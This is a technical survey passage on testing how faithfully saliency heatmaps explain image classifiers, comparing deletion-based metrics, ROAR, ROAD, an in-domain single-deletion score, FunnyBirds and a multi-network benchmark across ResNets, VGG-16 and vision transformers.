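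$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

Both models output 1.0, and their weights are the exact contributions of their inputs. Removing the inputs of $f_1$ from largest to smallest contribution gives cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model scores better only because it relies mainly on one input. Scores also depend on how a model combines its inputs. Models that needed only one input of each pair could reach at most 0.6, while models that needed both could reach 0.925.

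Edin and colleagues therefore rescale the score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{worst possible}}{\text{best possible} - \text{worst possible}}.$$

After rescaling, both linear models get 1. In tests of twelve language models, the best possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same data. Rescaling changed which models appeared most faithful, and the paper identified eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models on the unscaled score. The tests covered only text, but the argument applies to any network and any removal test.

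Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Edin and colleagues tried every order for texts of up to 12 words. For longer texts they used beam search, which builds the order step by step and keeps only the most promising partial orders. For a ViT's 196 patches, a beam of five would need about 96,000 runs of the network per image for each limit, and one of their datasets required a beam of 1,000. Beam search is also approximate, and it can come closer to the true limit on one network than on another.

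Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to approximate the best ranking of image features, which they define as the order with the largest area under the insertion curve. Evaluating every step is too slow, so they draw a random number $k$, show the classifier only the $k$ highest-ranked features and use the result to improve the ranking. The trained network can then rank the features of a new image in a single pass, without any change to the classifier. They present this as a fast explanation method and report that, on average, it beats existing ones on faithfulness. Training on the same quantity makes that a weak test of whether the heatmaps are right, but it also makes the method a plausible way to estimate the ceiling that Edin's correction needs.

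They also show that one ranking can be best at every step only if the best set of $n$ features is always part of the best set of $n+1$. Suppose patch C alone gives a confidence of 0.4, patches A and B alone give 0.1 each, and A and B together give 0.9, more than any other pair. The best single patch is C, but the best pair leaves it out, so no ranking is best at both steps. The ranking with the largest area is then a compromise between steps. Jiang and colleagues found that ResNets and transformers combine patches differently, so the two may violate this condition to different degrees.

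A ceiling also inherits the bias of the test that defines it. For a ResNet with black patches, the order that lowers confidence fastest may be the one that makes the picture look most like a crossword, and a heatmap that ranked the truly important patches first would then score below 1. The example ended in a tie because it assumed that both rankings were correct, which also made them the best possible orders under that fill. On a real network, nobody knows whether the correct ranking is also the best order unless the network has learned to handle images with patches blacked out.

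## Which tests compare different networks fairly?

Raw deletion and insertion scores still lead to opposite conclusions when researchers compare them across networks. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, scored six explanation methods on several ImageNet networks. All six had better deletion scores on a ResNet-101 than on a ViT-Base, but better insertion scores on the ViT. Integrated Gradients, for instance, scored 0.39 on the ResNet and 0.65 on the ViT for deletion (lower is better), and 0.40 and 0.54 for insertion (higher is better). Myana and colleagues rank methods on each network separately, so the contradiction has little effect on their study. Comparing how faithful heatmaps are between networks requires a different kind of test.

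A fair test has to meet three conditions. First, each network must have been trained on images altered in the same way as the test images, so that a fall in its score reflects lost information and not an unfamiliar fill in the removed area. Such a test is called in-domain. Second, the shape of the removed area must not reveal the class. Third, the result must depend on how well the heatmap matches the network's behaviour, and must not change when only the network's calibration changes, making it more or less confident overall.

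### Retraining after removal

The best-known attempt to make altered images familiar to the networks is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They computed a heatmap for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered training images. The score is the new networks' accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means better heatmaps, because the replaced pixels were needed to recognise the class.

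One experiment shows why retraining matters. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet images correctly. Removing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but ResNet-50s trained on images with the same damage reached 63.5%. About 63 of the 76 lost percentage points therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with damaged images, not from missing information.

Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the twelve useless features first, the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell early without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining accuracy stayed flat until all twelve useless features (75% of the total) were gone.

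On real photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients found the important pixels no better than a random ranking did. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, were clearly better than random.

ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one the heatmap explains, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. A small drop is weaker evidence that the original network didn't use those pixels. Suppose a network recognises cows only by the grass, and a faithful heatmap marks the grass. A new network trained on pictures without grass can learn to recognise the cow itself, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful heatmap gets a bad score.

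ROAR is unsuitable for comparing a ResNet with a ViT. Its score is accuracy, which doesn't change when a network's confidence is rescaled but does depend on how well each design learns from damaged pictures. ViTs need more training data than ResNets, so they might score differently even with equally good heatmaps. ROAR also requires a lot of training. The original study covered 18 explanation methods, five levels of damage and three datasets, with five runs for each combination, which required 1,350 trained networks for a single architecture.

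### Masks that give away the class

Retraining also creates a problem that Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) call class information leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If the two classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right", a good heatmap marks the object, so ROAR blanks out the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The retrained network can then tell the class from the position of the blank area. Accuracy stays at 100%, so a perfect heatmap gets the worst possible score.

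Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (which pixels were removed) and $x'$ the altered image. Mutual information, written $I$, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information that the remaining pixel values provide once the mask is known, which is the part a test should measure. The second is the information that the mask alone provides. The third is the information that the mask would add once the altered image is known.

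In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels reveal nothing, so the first term is 0. The mask reveals the side, so the second term is 1 bit. A flat-coloured hole shows exactly where the mask was, so the third term is 0. The total is 1 bit, enough to tell two classes apart without error.

The effect is large on real images. Rong and colleagues trained a small ResNet to sort CIFAR-10 images into their ten classes from masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

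Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It fills each one with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, one sixth for each direct neighbour and one twelfth for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 with a constant fill and 0.61 with the new one. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so they drop the retraining, which cuts computation by about 99%. Dropping it assumes that the fill itself barely affects the original network's output. They checked this by comparing rankings of explanation methods, and the fill might affect a ResNet and a ViT differently.

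Blurring a heatmap can also improve its ROAR and ROAD results, even though the blur uses only the heatmap and so can't add information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. The researchers trace this to the shape of the removed regions. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed, which takes out whole structures.

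Song and colleagues tested only ResNets, but their results also matter for comparing architectures. A Grad-CAM heatmap enlarged from a ResNet's 7×7 grid is smoother than one enlarged from a ViT's 14×14 grid, so removing pixels according to each heatmap leaves differently shaped holes, regardless of how faithful the heatmaps are.

### The in-domain single-deletion score

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) introduces the in-domain single-deletion score, a test for comparing networks on natural photographs. The test removes one patch at a time from an otherwise intact image, and it works in four steps.

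1. Fine-tune the network. Starting from its ImageNet weights, train it for 30 more passes through the data. In half of the training images, set one randomly chosen patch out of 16 to zero.
2. For each test image, compute the score of the correct class before the softmax, first on the intact image and then with each of the 16 patches blanked in turn. The drop in the class score is that patch's measured importance.
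3. Add up the heatmap's values inside each patch.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, and average it over all test images.

For image $n$ with patches $m = 1, \dots, P$, let $a_{n,m}$ be the heatmap's sum in patch $m$, $f(x_n)$ the class score on the intact image and $f(x_n^{(m)})$ the class score without that patch. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big(a_{n,1},\dots,a_{n,P}\big),\ \big(f(x_n)-f(x_n^{(1)}),\dots,f(x_n)-f(x_n^{(P)})\big)\Big),$$

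where $r$ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

The cow classifier can serve again, with four patches instead of 16 and invented drops.

| Patch | Drop in "cow" score | Rank by drop | Rank in grass-first heatmap | Rank in cow-first heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left grass | 3.0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Right grass | 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
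| Cow | 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Sky | 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

When no ranks are tied, the correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (P(P^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a patch's two ranks. For the grass-first heatmap, the squared differences are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the correlation is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. For the cow-first heatmap, they are 9, 1, 4 and 4, so it is $1 - 108/60 = -0.8$.

This procedure meets all three conditions. The altered images are familiar because the network saw the same mixture of intact images and images with one blank patch in training. Hesse and colleagues included 16 intact training images for every one with a given patch missing, to match the test, which compares the intact image with each of its 16 altered versions. The mask can't reveal the class because the blank patch is chosen at random in training, and the test blanks every patch of every image in turn.

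Calibration doesn't affect the result because only the order of the drops counts. If every class score were twice as large, the drops in the table would be 6.0, 4.0, 1.6 and 0.4, and both correlations would stay the same. A constant penalty for any hole in the image wouldn't change them either, since it would add the same amount to every drop.

### Checking the fine-tuned networks

Fine-tuning should teach a network to handle blank patches without changing it much otherwise. To test whether the networks had learned to handle them, Hesse and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with the most damaging of each image's 16 patches blanked. They chose that patch separately for each network.

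| Network | Intact, before | Intact, after | Worst patch blank, before | Worst patch blank, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 72.1% | 36.4% | 46.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.9% | 41.9% | 54.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4% | 82.7% | 57.9% | 64.6% |

ResNet-50 gained 12 points on the damaged images, while ViT-B/16 (the ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches) gained less than 7. That fits the earlier finding that blank patches mislead ResNets more, which left ResNet-50 with more to learn. Both networks still do much worse on damaged images than on intact ones, which Hesse and colleagues attribute to the loss of important information.

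The confidence in the correct class differed between each fine-tuned network and its original by an average of 0.049 for ResNet-50 and 0.028 for VGG-16, whereas the two original networks differed from each other by 0.133. Grad-CAM heatmaps differed by 0.047 for ResNet-50 and 0.039 for VGG-16 after fine-tuning, and by 0.193 between the two originals. These checks are reassuring, but they cover two convolutional networks and leave out the ViT, on which the comparison depends.

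The ranking of explanation methods barely depends on the test's settings. Replacing the zeros with random values gave a ranking that correlated at 0.99 with the original, and replacing them with a heavy blur gave a correlation of 0.96. Rankings from different training seeds correlated at 0.996 or higher. The number of patches has more effect on the size of the scores. With 64 patches, most methods' scores fell to between 0 and 0.06, too low to separate the methods, so Hesse and colleagues chose 16.

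### ViT-B/16 against ResNet-50 and VGG-16

Hesse and colleagues applied the test to 23 explanation methods. The best general-purpose method on ResNet-50 was a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from random noise instead of a black image. It scored 0.255, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.236, ordinary Integrated Gradients at 0.196 and RISE at 0.131. Even the best of these predicts the order of the patches poorly.

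Explanation methods generally scored highest on VGG-16, lower on ResNet-50 and lowest on ViT-B/16. The methods ranked in roughly the same order on all three networks. Of the two methods made for transformers, attention rollout ranked in the middle on the ViT, while Chefer and colleagues' relevance method tied for first with the noise-based Integrated Gradients, a general method. Even the relevance method doesn't seem to have closed the gap to the convolutional networks.

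Hesse and colleagues call one network better than another when most of the methods score higher on it, and they stress the order of the networks rather than the exact scores. Individual methods may therefore rank the networks differently.

The ranking of methods also depends on the test, as these results for ResNet-50 show. Higher is better in every column.

| Explanation method | Cumulative deletion | Single deletion, no fine-tuning | In-domain single deletion |
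|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise start | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| The same, absolute values | 0.273 | 0.209 | 0.125 |
| Integrated Gradients, black start | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| The same, absolute values | 0.264 | 0.174 | 0.111 |

Grad-CAM leads clearly before the network is fine-tuned to handle blank patches, but falls slightly behind afterward. The overall rankings with and without fine-tuning correlate at 0.89, so fine-tuning changes the order at the top more than the order as a whole. A study that used Grad-CAM on ResNets without fine-tuning would have overstated how faithful their heatmaps are.

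### Signed values and the trade-off with accuracy

Integrated Gradients can give a pixel a negative value, meaning that the pixel counts against the class. Many researchers discard the sign before scoring because absolute values do better on cumulative deletion. For single deletions, the table shows that signed values do better. The noise-based version scores 0.255 with the sign and 0.125 with absolute values.

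If removing a patch raises the class score by 2, because the patch shows something typical of another class, the drop in score is −2. The patch therefore belongs at the bottom of the ranking. A signed heatmap can rank it there, but a heatmap of absolute values may rank it near the top. Keeping the sign didn't help every method, though. Input times gradient scored 0.070 with the sign and 0.103 without it.

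Hesse and colleagues think the two tests disagree because of how much the altered image differs from the one the heatmap explains. Late in a cumulative test, nearly all of the image has been removed, but the heatmap still describes the intact image. When they recomputed the heatmap after every removal, the signed versions of Integrated Gradients and input times gradient became the best methods on cumulative deletion as well. This may partly explain rollout's middling result on transformers, since rollout can't mark a patch that counts against the answer.

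The score also falls as networks get more accurate. It dropped steadily from ResNet-18 through ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 to ResNet-152, and most methods scored lower on a ResNet-50 with wider layers. Relative to the accuracy gained, extra depth lowered the score more than extra width did. Removing batch normalisation from a ResNet-50 improved the score of every method Hesse and colleagues examined, while the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks fell from 76.9% to 75.1%.

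This trade-off complicates the comparison between architectures. After fine-tuning, ViT-B/16 was almost six points more accurate than ResNet-50, and VGG-16 was almost five points less accurate. Their faithfulness scores ranked in the reverse order, with VGG-16 highest and ViT-B/16 lowest. The ViT's low score may be due to attention, but it may also be due to whatever lowers the score of a ResNet-152.

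### FunnyBirds

A synthetic dataset avoids the fill. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) consists of computer-drawn birds with five removable parts. There are 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 6 kinds of wings, 4 kinds of feet and 9 tails, which allow 2,592 combinations, and the researchers picked 50 of these at random as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

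To remove a beak, the researchers rendered the scene again without it, so the background behind the beak became visible instead of a black square. They also removed random parts from half of the training images. A bird without its tail may fit several species, so the network learned to treat every species that matches the remaining parts as correct.

The evaluation covered 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Eighteen came from applying six general methods to each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Two more came from applying Rollout and Chefer's method to the ViT only, and the last four were networks designed to be explainable. All three standard networks classified at least 98% of the test birds correctly, so differences in accuracy can't account for the results as they might on ImageNet.

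Each combination received scores from 0 to 1 on three qualities.

Correctness is a single-deletion test on parts. The researchers remove each part in turn, record the drop in the class score, and correlate these drops with the heatmap's sums over the parts. They rescale the correlation $r$ to $(1+r)/2$, so 0.5 means no correlation.

Contrastivity checks whether the heatmap changes with the class. Suppose a bird shares its beak and tail with species A, and its wings and feet with species B. The heatmap for A should give more weight to the beak and tail than the heatmap for B does, and less to the wings and feet. A heatmap that ignored the class would do no better than chance.

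Completeness measures whether the parts marked by the heatmap are the ones the network needs. It averages three checks: whether the marked parts are enough to identify the species, whether the network's answer stays the same when only they remain, and whether it changes when they are removed. This average is balanced against a fourth check, which lowers the score if the heatmap marks parts that don't affect the network's answer.

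In each cell, the three numbers are completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

| Explanation method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95 / 0.67 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.59 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.65 / 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.97 / 0.69 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.63 / 0.74 |
| RISE | 0.79 / 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.79 / 0.75 |
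| Input times gradient | 0.84 / 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.54 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.51 / 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 / 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.70 / 0.48 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.81 / 0.76 / – |
| Chefer's method | – | – | 0.90 / 0.74 / 0.95 |

LIME, the sixth general method, has only a completeness score: 0.91 on VGG-16, 0.86 on ResNet-50 and 0.90 on the ViT.

With the same method, the ViT usually beats ResNet-50 on completeness (five of six methods) and correctness (four of five), but usually loses on contrastivity (four of five). VGG-16 beats both on most entries. Averaged over the five methods with a correctness score on all three networks, correctness is 0.68 for VGG-16, 0.66 for the ViT and 0.55 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's score corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.1.

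The methods made for transformers do well here. Chefer's method has the second-highest overall average of all 24 combinations, behind BagNet, a network designed to be explainable. But Grad-CAM on VGG-16 has the same overall average to two decimals, 0.86, and about the same correctness, so the ViT needs a specialised method to match a 2014 convolutional network with a standard one. Rollout's correctness of 0.76 is among the best, but it isn't class-specific, so the contrastivity test doesn't apply to it. Grad-CAM on the ViT produces a map for each class, but its contrastivity score of 0.48 is no better than chance.

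Some of these differences are too small to interpret. When Hesse and colleagues retrained the networks and rescored Integrated Gradients, the overall average changed by 0.005 on VGG-16, 0.008 on ResNet-50 and 0.035 on the ViT. The ViT leads ResNet-50 in completeness by only 0.02 with Integrated Gradients, while individual completeness checks on the ViT changed by as much as 0.11 between runs. The 0.23 gap in correctness for RISE is well above these changes.

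Correctness is also the fairest of the three scores for comparing networks. Two of the completeness checks depend on whether the network's answer changes when parts are missing, and a network that tolerates missing parts changes its answer less often, whatever the heatmap marks. Another check counts a part as unimportant if removing it lowers the class score by less than 5%. Adding 10 to every class score leaves the network's confidences unchanged, but a drop of 0.6 that was 6% of a score of 10 becomes 3% of a score of 20, so the check now counts the part as unimportant.

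### Two fair tests that disagree

ResNet-50's heatmaps scored as more faithful than the ViT's on ImageNet, but the ViT's were more correct on the synthetic birds. VGG-16's lead was the only result common to both tests. The flaws of ordinary deletion scores can't explain the conflict, because both tests are in-domain and use rank correlations.

The images are one likely reason that no method gets a correctness score above 0.59 on ResNet-50. The 50 species use few of the possible combinations of parts, so a network can often recognise a bird from two or three parts, and removing a single part may change its output very little. Jiang and colleagues found that ResNets can often reach the same answer from any of several small sets of patches. If that holds here, removing each part would cause only a small drop in ResNet-50's output, and ranking the parts by these drops would give a nearly arbitrary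 order, which would explain the low scores. Nobody has tested this explanation on the birds. Hesse and colleagues accept that their dataset doesn't fully represent natural images, and recommend using it alongside benchmarks that do.

Resolution may also matter. The birds' parts are small, and the 2023 study suggests that this lowers the scores of coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's and RISE's. Grad-CAM's grid has a quarter as many cells on ResNet-50 as on the ViT. Fine detail matters less in the ImageNet test, which uses 16 large patches, and coarse methods did slightly better there when the patches were even larger. Resolution can't fully explain the difference between the networks, because Integrated Gradients works at pixel level and also scores lower on ResNet-50 than on the ViT.

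Single deletions can't show what several patches do together, so they suit some networks better than others. BagNet, whose 33-pixel version scored 0.797 on the ImageNet test, gathers evidence from small image patches separately and adds it up, so removing one patch takes away little besides that patch's own contribution. In a ViT, every patch can influence every other from the first layer, so one number per patch is a rougher summary. The low score of ViT-B/16 may therefore reflect how the network combines evidence as much as how good its heatmaps are.

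A rank correlation also treats all differences in rank alike. If blanking 12 of the 16 patches changes the class score by almost nothing, the order of those 12 is mostly noise, and even a good heatmap won't reproduce it. A network that tolerates missing patches may have more such patches, which would lower its correlation. Fine-tuning gives the ResNets some of this tolerance, but accuracy on damaged images shows that the two kinds of network still aren't equally tolerant.

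An explanation method that blanks patches can have an advantage on these tests, because it may measure much the same thing as the test. Blanking each of the 16 patches and using the drops as the heatmap would score a perfect 1 on any network. For other methods, the test measures how well they predict those drops without measuring them directly.

Fine-tuning raises a different doubt, because the ImageNet scores come from networks fine-tuned on images with blank patches, and users mostly want explanations of networks that weren't. For ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the similarity checks make it plausible that the results carry over. For the ViT, the evidence is a 1.3-point rise in accuracy on intact images, which doesn't show whether it still relies on the same parts of the image. In FunnyBirds, the network tested is the one being explained, but half of its training was on birds with parts removed.

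*Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) tries to combine the strengths of the two designs. It removes object parts from real photographs and fills the gaps with generated content, so the images look natural and the network needs no training on synthetic birds. It compares seven explanation methods on vision transformers but includes no convolutional network.

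## What did a controlled comparison on natural images find?

The fair tests compare a single ViT with convolutional networks, mostly ResNets and VGG-16, and leave out Swin and other hierarchical transformers. The widest comparison so far is an August 2026 preprint by Nishankar and colleagues, who ran 13 explanation methods on eight networks with the same images, preprocessing and scoring code. However, they measured faithfulness with ordinary removal tests on networks that were not specially trained to handle missing pixels.

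### Eight networks, thirteen methods

The benchmark includes one purely convolutional network, ResNet-50, and one plain transformer, ViT-B/16. Swin-B computes attention within windows. PVT-v2 lets each patch attend to the whole image but shrinks the keys and values first to save computation. MaxViT-S attends within local blocks and then across a sparse grid that spans the image, and MobileViT-v2 mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The last two, EfficientViT-B1 and B2, use linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a formula that needs less computation.

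Attention rollout and AttnLRP run only on ViT-B/16, and the remaining eleven methods run on all eight networks. Six of them use gradients: saliency (the absolute value of the plain gradient), Integrated Gradients, input times gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses random starting points. The other five are Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, occlusion, RISE and LIME.

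The 1,000 test images come from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with pixel-level object outlines. Each heatmap explains the class the network predicted. Before scoring, the researchers took the absolute values of each heatmap and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, although discarding the sign had halved the best method's score in the in-domain test on ResNet-50.

### Faithfulness Correlation

Faithfulness Correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, hides random sets of pixels and checks whether the sets with more total importance cause larger drops in the class score. DEEL-AI's *mu fidelity*, a page of software documentation, gives the formula. For a heatmap $a$, a network $f$, an image $x$ and random pixel sets $S$ of fixed size,

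$$\text{FC} = \text{Corr}_S\left(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S})\right),$$

where $x_S$ is the image with the pixels in $S$ replaced by the fill. Nishankar and colleagues computed it with Quantus, a toolkit for scoring heatmaps. Quantus uses black as the default fill, sets of 224 pixels and 100 sets per image. The benchmark kept the set size but cut the number of sets to 20 to save time.

All the averages lay between −0.072 and 0.085. The researchers ranked the eleven shared methods on each network and applied a Friedman test, which checks whether some methods rank consistently higher than others. It gave $p = 0.57$, so the data can't rule out that all eleven are equally good.

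The small size of the sets probably explains much of this. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so each randomly scattered set covers less than half a percent of it. The object fills 18% of an average image, so a set contains about 40 object pixels, give or take six. The sets are therefore much alike, and the small differences in class score may depend more on how the network reacts to black specks than on what the specks cover.

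Twenty sets are also very few for a correlation. When two unrelated quantities are measured 20 times, their correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$. The benchmark's standard deviations between images were 0.22 to 0.25, about what chance alone would produce. According to Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis*, the metric is likely to be sensitive to the fill, the set size and the number of sets. Nishankar and colleagues therefore limit their negative result to this configuration.

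The averages vary more than they should, which raises doubt about the sample size. The preprint gives 1,000 images for every entry, and with that many, chance would leave each average within about 0.007 of zero. On the last five networks (PVT-v2 to EfficientViT-B2), the typical distance from zero is about 0.036, close to what 50 images would give. Reusing the same random pixels for every image might explain part of that. But 53 of the 55 pointing-game scores for the shared methods on these networks are even hundredths, such as 0.62 or 0.88, as expected from counting hits over 50 images and very unlikely with 1,000. The researchers plan to release the results for individual images once a journal accepts the paper, which would settle the matter. Until then, small differences in any of these scores deserve little weight.

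### Faithfulness Estimate

The second faithfulness metric, Faithfulness Estimate (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), separates the methods somewhat better. It hides groups of pixels chosen by their rank in the heatmap, then correlates the drop in the predicted class's probability with the importance of the hidden pixels. The benchmark used groups of 448 pixels, or 112 groups per image. Quantus uses a rank correlation by default and again fills the hidden pixels with black.

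Suppose three groups of pixels have total importances of 9, 4 and 1, and hiding them lowers the probability by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The heatmap ranks the first group correctly but swaps the other two, so the rank correlation is $1 - 6 \cdot 2/(3 \cdot 8) = 0.5$. A negative score means that hiding the pixels the heatmap ranks highest tends to lower the probability least.

The table gives six of the methods and the average over all eleven shared methods.

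| Network | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | RISE | Average of eleven methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.138 | 0.035 | 0.107 | 0.229 | 0.160 | 0.170 | 0.104 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.050 | 0.016 | −0.034 | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.089 | −0.002 |
| Swin-B | 0.159 | 0.079 | 0.030 | 0.052 | −0.045 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.228 | 0.213 | −0.269 | −0.005 | 0.008 | −0.009 | −0.001 |
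| MaxViT-S | 0.307 | −0.056 | −0.328 | −0.093 | 0.153 | 0.065 | −0.011 |
| MobileViT | 0.044 | 0.011 | −0.037 | −0.005 | −0.014 | 0.134 | 0.024 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.114 | 0.076 | 0.132 | 0.149 | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.117 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.156 | 0.028 | 0.085 | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.151 | 0.076 |

ResNet-50 scores higher than ViT-B/16 with all eleven methods. AttnLRP and rollout, the two methods made for transformers, don't close the gap. On the ViT, AttnLRP scores −0.025 and rollout scores −0.120, the lowest of any method. Most methods also scored higher on ResNet-50 in the in-domain test on ImageNet.

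These results don't show that convolutional networks generally rank above transformers. Saliency scores higher on Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S and EfficientViT-B2 than on ResNet-50. EfficientViT-B1 has a slightly higher average than ResNet-50 and scores higher with eight of the eleven methods. When each network is paired with its best method, MaxViT-S with saliency is first at 0.307, and ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM is third at 0.229, almost level with PVT-v2. ViT-B/16 still comes last, at 0.089 with RISE.

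The metric also has the missing-pixel problem, because the effect of the fill depends on the shape of the removed area. The top 448 pixels of a Grad-CAM map may form a single patch about 21 pixels across, while those of a saliency map are specks spread over the image.

A ViT's tolerance of missing pixels may lower its scores even more here than in the in-domain test, because each group covers less than 1% of the image. If the ViT's 112 drops are mostly noise, that could explain why the ResNet leads with all eleven methods. Nobody has checked how large the drops were on each network.

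### Differences in size and training

The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't separate architecture from size. They draw conclusions only about the direction of a failure, not its magnitude. The networks are also public pretrained models, and the benchmark didn't match their training. Because ResNet-50 is the only convolutional network in the study, a difference between it and the transformers may reflect something particular to that network.

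The significance tests treat the eight networks as repeated trials and check whether one explanation method consistently ranks above another, so they don't show whether heatmaps score higher on one network than on another. Even between methods, the follow-up test counts a difference as significant only if the average ranks are at least 5.34 places apart out of eleven. For Faithfulness Estimate, the first test gave $p = 0.011$, which rose to 0.055 after correction for testing five metrics, and the researchers call that result inconclusive.

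The whole benchmark also used only one random seed. The published table gives no spread for Faithfulness Estimate, so it is unclear whether GradientSHAP's scores of 0.034 on ResNet-50 and 0.025 on ViT-B/16 really differ. GradientSHAP's scores are also suspiciously round. In the three-decimal tables for stability and heatmap concentration, all its scores on the seven transformers end in zero.

### How much of the heatmap falls on the object

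Because the faithfulness scores were weak, the researchers put more weight on localisation, which is evidence of plausibility. Their first measure, the pointing game, was nearly useless on these images. The bounding boxes cover 59% of the average image, so a random point scores about 0.6 and any compact heatmap that peaks near the centre scores close to 1. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92.

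They therefore rely on the energy-based pointing game, which uses the exact outline of the object and the whole heatmap:

$$\text{energy score} = \frac{\text{sum of the heatmap values inside the outline}}{\text{sum of all heatmap values}}.$$

A uniform heatmap would score 0.18, the average share of the image that the object covers. Nishankar and colleagues computed the score for six methods.

| Network | Saliency | Input times gradient | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
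|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Swin-B | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| MobileViT | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
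| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing-game score on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT, but put only 51% to 60% of its energy on the object. With Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 scored almost the same, at 0.58 and 0.56. With the four gradient methods, ResNet-50 scored 0.06 to 0.18 higher, so whether the two models differ much depends on the method.

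### Grad-CAM and linear attention

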